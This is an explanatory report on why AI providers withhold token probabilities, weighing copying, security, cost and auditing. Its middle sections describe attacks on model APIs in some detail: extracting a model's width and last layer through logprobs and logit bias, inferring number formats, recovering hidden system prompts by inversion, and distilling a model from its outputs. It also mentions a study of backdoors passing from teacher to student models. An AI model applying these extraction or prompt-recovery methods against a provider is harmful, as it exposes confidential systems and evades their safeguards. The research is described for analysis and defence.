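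OpenAI presents this number as the probability that a statement about the input is true, so it differs from a token probability regardless of how the system computes it. It also can't show what else a model might have written in answer to an open question, because the developer has to supply the options.

Several other companies sell similar models. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested six of them from five vendors on 100 logs from an AI agent that handled apartment rentals. Each model gave the probability that a log contained an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's model was the best at separating the faulty logs from the others.

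Husain and Saha warn against relying on the default threshold, which counts anything at 0.50 or above as an error. If a model gives every faulty log a probability of 0.40 and every other log 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 would sort the logs perfectly, but the default would miss every faulty log. Users of these products therefore still need labelled examples to choose a threshold, as they do with stated probabilities and sampled answers.

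### Explanations other than copying

OpenAI's guide and changelog and Anthropic's compatibility page list the restrictions without explaining them. Google gives a reason only for the Interactions API. All other explanations are inferred, including the common suggestion that providers want to stop others from copying their models. Several less-discussed explanations fit some of the facts.

**Hidden reasoning.** Providers that hide a model's reasoning trace might worry that logprobs would expose it. Logprobs for the trace would reveal its words, but a provider can avoid that by returning logprobs only for the final answer. These could still reveal a little about the reasoning. If "King Charles" has a probability of 0.999, the model probably settled the question in its trace, while 0.7 would suggest that some doubt remained.

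Protecting the reasoning trace may be one motive, since it would explain why OpenAI's rule depends on whether reasoning is on. But it can't be the only one, because OpenAI also returned no logprobs for the chat version of GPT-5, which had no trace to protect. The explanation also fits Google less well, since Google returned logprobs for answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model.

OpenAI may withhold logprobs because it considers them misleading after a long reasoning trace, when they reveal little about the model's uncertainty. This explanation fits the same rule equally well. OpenAI also tells developers to remove temperature and top_p (a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens) whenever reasoning is on. Together, the three restrictions look more like a general decision to drop token-level settings for reasoning models than a specific worry about logprobs. But if usefulness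 were the only concern, a warning in the documentation would have been enough.

Logprobs can raise costs and slow responses because they make replies much larger. In DeepInfra's format, each alternative takes about 40 characters, so 20 alternatives add roughly 800 characters per token. A 1,000-token reply with about 4,000 characters of text would come with about 800,000 characters of logprobs.

Token probabilities also give engineers one more feature to maintain. Many providers speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. The large model still computes its own probabilities during the check, but the serving software has to collect them and match them to the right tokens. The server errors on GPT-5.2 and its successors, and Google's early daily limit, suggest such burdens are real.

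The cost of returning token probabilities doesn't seem large enough to explain why some providers refuse to return them at all. DeepInfra offers 20 alternatives as an ordinary option, and OpenAI returns logprobs for GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off. A provider worried only about cost could charge for logprobs or allow fewer alternatives.

The same prompt sent twice can produce slightly different logprobs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in groups, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers.

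The differences are usually small. In the example about Australia's capital, raising the top logit from 4 to 4.01 would change the probability of "Canberra" from 0.831 to 0.832. Providers might prefer not to answer questions about such differences, but the older models that returned logprobs had the same problem, so this is probably the weakest of the explanations.

People misread token probabilities, and providers have sometimes encouraged it. Dong's guide for Google calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and suggests accepting a classification only when its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. That threshold is of little use unless the developer has checked how often answers above it are right. The sample output in DeepInfra's documentation is impossible, because its probabilities for the next token add up to 126%. It gives "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey" logprobs of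 −0.0023, −1.42 and −3.87, which correspond to probabilities of 99.8%, 24.2% and 2.1%.

Withholding logprobs doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because users can ask the model to write a probability instead. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a developer told GPT-4.1 to write the probability that a news story was real, to ten decimal places. When the model wrote values such as 0.96 and 0.2, the developer suspected that the API was cutting off digits. The model was writing its estimate as text, and extra digits wouldn't have made it more precise. OpenAI also sells probabilities through the Decisions API, which is hard to reconcile with a general wish to protect users from misleading numbers.

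In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 stopped returning logprobs through Google's developer API but continued to return them through Vertex AI. None of the explanations above explains this well, because the probabilities would have been equally useful and equally easy to misread through either service. The two services may have run on different software. Google may also have cared who was collecting the probabilities, since Vertex AI serves business customers, who are easier to identify and hold to a contract.

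## What can an outsider learn or copy from token probabilities?

A provider may want to stop outsiders from learning how its model is built, reading the model's private instructions, or copying its abilities to compete with it. Researchers have measured how much token probabilities help an outsider do each of these.

### Counting dimensions

At each position in a text, the network condenses what it has read into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector *h*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of *d* weights, which are the same for every prompt. To get a token's logit, the last layer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If the weights form a matrix *W* with one row per token, then

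$$z = Wh$$

The model's width, *d*, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose the made-up model that completes "The capital of Australia is" has a width of 2. Its weights are (1, 2) for "Canberra", (1, 0) for "Sydney", (0, 1) for "Melbourne" and (0, 0) for "Perth". If the prompt produces the hidden vector (2, 1), the logit for "Canberra" is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the other logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the original example.

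An outsider sees logprobs instead of logits. But the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit at a given position (4.185 in this case), so subtracting one token's logprob from the others recovers the differences between the logits. The table shows these differences for three prompts, with the tokens in the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logprobs | Logprobs minus Perth's |
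|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | (2, 1) | −0.185, −2.185, −3.185, −4.185 | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| The largest city in Australia is | (3, −1) | −2.185, −0.185, −4.185, −3.185 | 1, 3, −1, 0 |
| Australia's parliament meets in | (−1, 2) | −0.362, −4.362, −1.362, −3.362 | 3, −1, 2, 0 |

In the last column, the third row equals the first minus the second. With a width of 2, any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows. With a width of 3, the third row would almost certainly not have been such a combination. An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting outputs until new ones are just combinations of earlier ones. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, is the width *d*.

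The outputs also partly reveal the weights. In every row, Canberra's number equals Sydney's plus twice Melbourne's, so anyone who notices this can work out the fourth logprob from the other three. They still can't recover *W* exactly, because doubling every weight and halving every hidden vector would give the same outputs. In general, the outputs determine *W* only up to an unknown *d* × *d* matrix.

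Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. Researchers use singular value decomposition, which separates the outputs into directions and measures how much they vary along each. The variation drops almost to zero after the first *d* directions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open-weight models and came within one dimension of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757.

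### What researchers extracted from OpenAI's models

This method needs the logprobs of more than *d* tokens for each prompt, and OpenAI's API returned only five at the time. But the API had a logit bias setting that let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. Suppose an API shows only the top two tokens, and a user adds 10 to Perth's logit. If the list then shows "Perth" with a logprob 6 higher than "Canberra", Perth's logit was originally 4 lower. A user could recover the whole distribution by repeating this with the other tokens.

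With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

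OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers also extracted the last layer of ada and babbage, up to the unknown matrix, and then deleted the data. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers aren't linear.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed much the same method. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the variation dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. Since widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count, they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may be about that size. This estimate is much less certain than the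 dimension count, because a model can contain many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues warned the providers they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Developers noticed that OpenAI's API had begun to return logprobs computed before any bias was added, so biasing a token no longer revealed its logprob.

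This is the clearest documented case of providers restricting token probabilities for security reasons. However, OpenAI could block the attack without withholding logprobs altogether, and it continued to offer up to 20 alternatives per token on its chat models. The attack therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI later returned no logprobs for its reasoning models.

Removing logprobs but keeping logit bias would have been the weaker defence, because a user can still find a token's logit by checking how much bias makes it the top choice. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough full outputs from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo at about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them. Carlini and colleagues found more efficient methods and put the difference at about tenfold. Neither team knew of a way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias, though Carlini and colleagues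 warned that other settings might also leak information.

Finlayson and colleagues saw little harm in any of this. They point out that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that outsiders can use the same measurements to check which model a provider is serving.

### How a model stores its numbers

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed how to infer the number format in which a model stores its logits from just 20 logprobs, without logit bias. Companies rarely disclose these formats, which affect the speed and cost of running a model.

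In the example about Australia's capital, adding 4.185 to each logprob gives 4, 2, 1 and 0. Adding the same amount to four arbitrary numbers would almost never make them all whole, so an outsider could guess that this model stores its logits as whole numbers.

Real formats have finer grids. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 1 are about 0.008 apart, while in the 32-bit format FP32 they are about 0.0000001 apart. The method searches for a single shift that puts all 20 logprobs on a format's grid. In an example from the post *precision extraction*, adding about 3.1374 to logprobs such as −1.0124 and −2.3718 gives 2.125 and 0.765625, which BF16 can store exactly. The chance that 20 BF16 values would all fit the next coarser kind of grid by accident is around 1 in 10³⁰.

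The researchers ran 100 prompts on each of ten OpenAI and Google models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. For every model, at least 97% of prompts gave the same result, though nobody outside the companies can confirm the results. The FP32 results are less certain, because any later 32-bit calculation would hide the coarser rounding of a lower-precision format. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and the rest of the network may use other formats.

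Zhang, Rando and colleagues call this a relatively minor leak and say that random noise in the logprobs would stop it completely. They also say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs from their leading models because of other known vulnerabilities. None of those companies has given that reason publicly, so the explanation is the researchers' interpretation.

### Recovering hidden prompts

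Many products add secret instructions before the user's message. The next-token distribution depends on the whole text so far, so it contains traces of those instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced a single word near the start of Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the distributions much later in the text. The probabilities of the most likely tokens were almost unchanged, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

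Researchers trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities Llama 2 7B gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary at the first position after the prompt. For prompts of up to 64 tokens, it recovered 27% exactly from the base version's probabilities and 23% from the chat version's. A similar model given only one sampled reply from the chat version recovered none exactly, though it often got many of the words right.

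*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with the rank argument. About *d* logprobs contain the same information as the full distribution, which made it practical to use many positions of the reply instead of one. Using more positions helps because some words of the prompt affect the probabilities only later in the reply. The table shows the share of prompts that different methods recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat.

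| Hidden prompts | Text of replies only | Probabilities at one position | Probabilities over 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Conversations with an assistant | 1% | 7% | 13% |

The probabilities helped a lot, but a text-only method still recovered about a fifth of the instructions. The attack was less successful on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where with 32 positions it recovered 33% of general instructions, 22% of code requests and 5% of conversations.

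Companies mostly want to protect system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave in a product. System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the reconstructions scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for word overlap, compared with 25 and 32 for the text-only method. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores of 38 and 34 to 51 and 44. A reconstruction with that much overlap might reveal what the instructions are about, but it wouldn't reproduce them exactly.

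The attack also needs far more logprobs than most APIs provide. Nazir and colleagues estimated that it would need about 4,600 per position for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while most APIs that return logprobs show 5 to 20. The attack must also be trained on outputs from the target model. When they applied a version trained on Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B, it scored 38 for word overlap, well below the text-only method's 61.

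*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict details of a model's input from the logits it produced while answering a question. Even with only the top 20 logits, they predicted many details that the question hadn't asked about better than chance. Someone who sees the top 20 logprobs might therefore learn a little about private material in the input, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

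### What a copy learns from one word

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the training changes when the teacher's probabilities aren't available. If *q* is the teacher's next-token distribution and *p* the student's, the loss is the divergence between them, added up over all positions *t*:

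$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = \sum_t D(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

If the developer has only the teacher's text, each distribution *q* is replaced by one that gives a probability of 1 to the token *x* the teacher actually wrote. The loss then becomes the ordinary one for training on text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln p_t(x_t)$$

With either loss, training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The table shows the push on each logit for a student that has learned nothing about Australia and gives each of the four cities a probability of 0.25.

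| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Push from the full distribution | +0.581 | −0.138 | −0.209 | −0.235 |
| Push if the teacher wrote "Canberra" | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Push if the teacher wrote "Sydney" | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

From the full distribution, the student learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "Perth". When it trains on the single word "Canberra", all the other cities count as equally wrong, but in 11% of cases the sampled word is "Sydney" instead. Over many samples, the training updates average out to those from the full distribution, so the text contains the same information as the probabilities, spread over many replies. A developer would need roughly 6,500 samples of this one position to estimate Perth's probability to within about 10% of its value,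 whereas a single call with logprobs gives it almost exactly.

The practical advantage is much smaller than that number suggests. A student model doesn't need an exact probability for "Perth" to answer well. It also learns from millions of positions, many of them similar, so errors at one position can cancel out errors at another.

Twenty alternatives per token are enough for this kind of training. Khanbayov and Kurban report in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) that published projects kept between 10 and 128 alternatives, even though the developers could often read all the teacher's probabilities. A short list doesn't determine the rest of the distribution, however. In tests on seven open-weight models with widths *d* from 2,048 to 8,192, they could reconstruct the full distribution exactly only with about *d* + 1 probabilities, as in the toy model, where three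 logprobs determine the fourth.

The missing probability can cause errors in training. Developers usually rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1, so the student gets no direct signal about how much probability belongs outside the list. In one of Khanbayov and Kurban's examples, the teacher puts 20% outside the list and the student puts 60% there, yet the student's loss is zero. They found that this mattered in practice, but less than the choice of teacher and student.

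### Measured gains from token probabilities

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured how much of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, passed from teacher models to students distilled with and without the teacher's logits. Students that learned from text alone picked up 77% of the effect seen with logits in a Qwen model and 49% in a Llama model. The logits helped, but a planted behaviour may not transfer in the same way as a useful ability such as solving maths problems.

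In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for maths, using a larger Qwen3 model as its teacher. The scores are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | What the teacher supplies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6% |
| Imitate the teacher's solutions | Text | 17.3% |
| Match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own attempts | Logits | 32.8% |
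| A newer version of the same method | Logits | 35.3% |
| Learn from checklists based on the teacher's solutions | Text | 45.9% |

The student that learned from logits scored 32.8%, the one that imitated written solutions scored 17.3%, and the teacher scored 56.5%. The gap of about 15 points between the students may not come from the probabilities alone, because only the student that used logits got feedback on its own attempts.

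The last method shows how much that feedback matters. The teacher writes four solutions to each problem, compares them with eight attempts by the student, and produces a checklist of 4 to 12 criteria, such as whether each step follows from the last. It then marks the student's attempts against the checklist, and the student learns to score higher. The method uses only text, but it beat both methods that use logits. On one problem set, it matched the best score of the simpler logit method with about a tenth as many training problems.

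One reason is that the teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to whether the student's attempts were right. They had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing, while the checklist scores had an AUROC of 0.90. Hong and colleagues suggest that a teacher can give a high probability to fluent but faulty reasoning and a low one to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style.

The checklist method also worked with a commercial teacher that supplied only text, the chat version of GPT-5.2. It raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 24.2% to 65.0%. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced another text-only method, generative adversarial distillation, which trains a separate model to tell the student's replies from the teacher's and rewards the student for replies that look like the teacher's. In Hong and colleagues' test,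 the student scored only 27.5% with this method.

The method with logits requires the teacher to score text that the student wrote, which an API may not allow even if it returns logprobs. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for text in the prompt, but by 2024 it returned them only for tokens the model generated. The 15-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how much a competitor gains from the logprobs that commercial APIs have offered in recent years.

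Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, tested copying from a commercial API. They trained Llama 3 8B (the student) on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo (the teacher) to just 64 questions. In their text-only method, LoRD, the student generates two replies to each question. After some training on the teacher's reply, LoRD reinforces whichever of the two has become more likely, treating it as closer to the teacher. They also trained comparison students on the text alone and on the probabilities that the API returned.

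| Model | Accuracy on PIQA (physical common sense) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 62.2% | 39.1% |
| Trained on text | 76.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained with the API's probabilities | 75.9% | 46.3% |
| LoRD | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Teacher | 82.8% | 41.4% |

The probabilities made no difference on PIQA. On TruthfulQA they seemed to help, but the student trained on them scored higher than its teacher, and results for the student trained on text varied widely between runs. The test is too small to show whether probabilities help in general, but it does show that a student can learn a narrow task from very little text.

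### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude to improve their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that AI companies routinely and legitimately distil their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

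In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI.

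By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation attacks on Claude. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation that targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Some companies also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude or secretly passed their own customers' requests to it.

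The same month, US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale.

The exchange counts come from the companies making the accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

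The campaigns against Claude almost certainly didn't use token probabilities, because Anthropic's API doesn't return them. If Anthropic is right, its competitors thought text alone was worth creating thousands of fake accounts to get. OpenAI's case is less clear because some of its models return logprobs. But its reasoning models don't, and they are the more likely targets for anyone who wants to copy advanced abilities.

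The methods in these accusations also show that a competitor might want reasoning traces more than probabilities. A reasoning trace shows how to solve a problem step by step, while logprobs for the final answer mostly show that the answer was already settled.

### How much withholding protects

If a provider withholds all logprobs, outsiders can't infer a model's number formats from its outputs. Withholding them also blocks the cheapest ways to measure a model's width, but so does removing logit bias or returning logprobs from before the bias is applied. These details have limited commercial value, and a provider could protect them while still returning some logprobs. According to *precision extraction*, the AI company Cohere returns a logprob for each generated token but none for the alternatives, which is enough to defeat that paper's attack. Adding random noise would also work, though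 Carlini and colleagues warn that enough noise to stop their own attack could make the logprobs less useful.

Withholding token probabilities makes other kinds of extraction harder but doesn't prevent them. A user can still estimate next-token probabilities by running the same prompt many times, but estimating those of unlikely tokens takes thousands of runs. Recovering a prompt from a model's replies becomes less accurate without probabilities, although text-only methods continue to improve. *PTP* (2026), for example, trains a model to read replies backwards and reconstruct the prompts that led to them. Text can also reveal some of a provider's settings. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues worked out from generated text whether a system drew only from its most likely tokens (*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, 2023).

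The strongest reason to return no logprobs at all is that competitors can use them to train a copy of the model. Adding enough noise to hide a number format would hardly slow this training, because the student model averages over many examples. Limiting the output to 20 alternatives per token wouldn't prevent it either, since some distillation projects use no more than that. A provider might reasonably want to deny competitors even a modest saving, especially if few of its customers use logprobs.

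But withholding token probabilities probably does little to prevent copying. The best text-only method in Hong and colleagues' comparison beat the methods that used logits, and the largest reported copying campaigns targeted a model that had never offered logits. Detecting suspicious accounts and hiding reasoning traces probably help more, though these measures also have gaps. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be fairly easy to stop, but keeping competitors from buying conversations from third parties is much harder.

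## What do users, researchers and auditors lose when token probabilities are withheld?

When a provider withholds token probabilities from competitors, it also withholds them from developers who use models to sort and score things, researchers, and anyone who wants to check that the provider is serving the model it advertises. People who only chat with a model won't notice.

### Scores for classification

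Suppose a company uses a model to decide whether customer messages are complaints, and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". If the API returns logprobs, a single call might show that "Yes" has a logprob of −0.357, or a probability of 0.70. The company can rank thousands of messages by this probability and have its staff read the most likely complaints first. Without logprobs, each call returns only "Yes" or "No", and the company has to repeat the call to learn how close the decision was.

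| | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true probability is 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of ranking a message at 0.62 above one at 0.70 (ties count half) | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of never seeing a "Yes" that has a probability of 0.01 | 82% | 37% |

One call with logprobs avoids all three errors, although logprobs vary slightly between identical requests. The last row matters most for rare and serious cases. A company that screens messages for threats may want a person to read every message to which the model assigns more than a 1% probability of being a threat, and twenty runs are usually too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

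Logprobs also give finer scores on a scale. If a model grades an essay from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, the average grade is 3.2, but half of all runs return "3". Without logprobs, a user has to estimate this average from repeated runs, with a standard error of 0.19 over 20 runs and 0.09 over 100.

With either method, the company still needs labelled examples to find out how many of the messages scored at 70% really are complaints.

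An essay republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes logprobs as one of the most useful signals developers have of a model's confidence. It argues that even 20 alternatives are too few for larger classification tasks. With 50 possible labels, at least 30 would have no score, and the developer would know only that each was no more likely than the twentieth token on the list.

Withholding token probabilities matters less for models that always reason. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning per message, labelling 10,000 messages costs $50 in output with one run each and $1,000 with twenty. Logprobs wouldn't save much of the extra $950, because the label's probability is usually close to 1 by the time the reasoning ends. A developer who wants cheap graded scores needs both an API that returns logprobs and a model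 that can answer without reasoning.

### Noticing that a model has changed

Providers often sell access to a fixed version of a model, but customers can't see whether it stays fixed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cite three incidents that year in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. To catch such changes very cheaply, they propose sending the single letter "x", requesting one token of output, and recording the logprobs of the most likely tokens.

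Because of the fluctuations in logprobs, comparing two replies isn't enough. The researchers collect ten replies from each period and average each token's logprob within the period. If the averages for token *i* are *a*ᵢ before and *b*ᵢ after, the test statistic over *n* tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

Suppose one token's average goes from −1.02 to −1.10 and another's from −2.50 to −2.44, so *S* is 0.07. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the twenty replies into two random groups of ten and recompute *S* each time. If only 3 in 1,000 shuffles give 0.07 or more, the model has very likely changed.

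They made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise to different degrees, then tested the method on these copies. In the table, AUROC is the chance that an altered copy gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. The costs are for one round of requests per hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
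| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text comparison | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

So the claimed thousandfold saving holds up, but the advantage in accuracy over the benchmark is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 against 0.802–0.944). The advantage is clearest for small changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, logprob tracking worked well after a thousandth were deleted, while the benchmark needed about a sixteenth and the text comparison needed half.

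The method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, on one conversation. LoRA, a widely used technique that needs fewer computing resources, makes much smaller changes, and all three methods detected them poorly. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if *S* was above 1, meaning that token probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average. At that threshold, the method would have missed the tiny changes it caught in the laboratory.

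Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 flagged changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply. The other two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software. One flagged change was probably superficial, affecting only how the provider turned tokens into text.

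Withholding logprobs hurts outside watchdogs more than large customers. A business that depends on one model could easily afford $332 a year for the benchmark, but an independent monitor would have to pay about $63,000 a year to follow all 189 endpoints that way, compared with $26 using logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public monitor of five models that shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned logprobs.

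Providers can also obstruct the test without removing logprobs. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still allowed one. A provider could also store its old logprobs for the prompt "x" and keep returning them after a change, but varying the prompts would make that harder.

### Checking that the advertised model is the real one

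Tracking compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't catch a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A provider might advertise a large open-weight model but serve a smaller one, or a quantised version, which stores the weights with fewer bits and costs less to run.

Methods that used only text mostly failed to detect quantisation:

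- Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies per version told quantised models from the originals 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% for entirely different models.
- Asking the model what it was gave at most a family name and a developer. A system prompt telling it to claim another identity usually worked.
- Benchmarks barely separated the versions. Quantising Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8% and raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 29.6% to 33.2%.
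- A statistical comparison of replies had some success with the larger models. But if the provider sent only one request in five to the quantised version, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software, because even quantisation shifts them. An auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and compares the two sets of logprobs. But Cai and colleagues also found that the logprobs of one unmodified model varied with the software and the type of chip, so the auditor has to know how much variation to expect when the model hasn't been changed. Their main evidence on logprobs compares several such set-ups and doesn't provide a detection rate to compare with the results for text.

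The comparison also requires a copy of the model, so it works for open-weight models, where many hosts return logprobs anyway. It doesn't help customers of GPT or Claude, who have no copy. If Anthropic began to return logprobs, its customers could track changes in Claude but still couldn't verify which model they had been getting.

Some chips can run a model in a sealed environment and certify which code and weights they loaded, without needing logprobs. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3%. This certification gives much better assurance than any comparison of outputs, but it is available only if the provider offers it.

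### Which models researchers can study

Access to probabilities also affects which models researchers choose. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's moral choices fit any consistent ranking. For example, a model that judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disrespect should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect.

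The researchers wrote prompts with two short descriptions of wrongdoing, labelled 1 and 2, and read the probability of each label as the first token of the reply. Seven moral principles give 21 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, for 252 choices per model.

One study left out Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities. It ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick without reasoning because comparable probabilities could not be read after reasoning. In 36 of 60 sets of 21 choices, the model's majority preferences fitted a single ranking. But in 26 of 30 cases, showing the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking or whether one existed.

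Averaging each model's probabilities over all severities and both orders hid this instability. Four of the five models then appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst offence, but for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

Repeated sampling could have replaced the probabilities, though with less precision. Suppose a model follows a fixed ranking but favours the worse option in each pair only 60% of the time. The chance that the majority answer matches the ranking in all 21 pairs is 0.3% with 20 runs per pair and 56% with 100. Strong preferences would need far fewer runs.

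Running all 252 choices a hundred times takes 25,200 calls. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, these would cost about $130 if each call used a 100-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning. Researchers can therefore afford to study closed reasoning models this way, and they leave these models out partly for convenience. Without token probabilities, though, it is harder to tell an inconsistent model from a noisy measurement.

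Findings from models that expose their probabilities may not apply to models that withhold them. In this study, GPT-5.2 met a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the probability to be on the right side of every pair, in 6 of 12 sets. Of the two open-weight models, Llama met it in one set and DeepSeek in none, so anyone who had tested only those two would have underestimated GPT-5.2. But Gemini and Grok, which are also closed, did no better than the open-weight models. How a company trained a particular model seems to matter more here than whether it publishes the weights.

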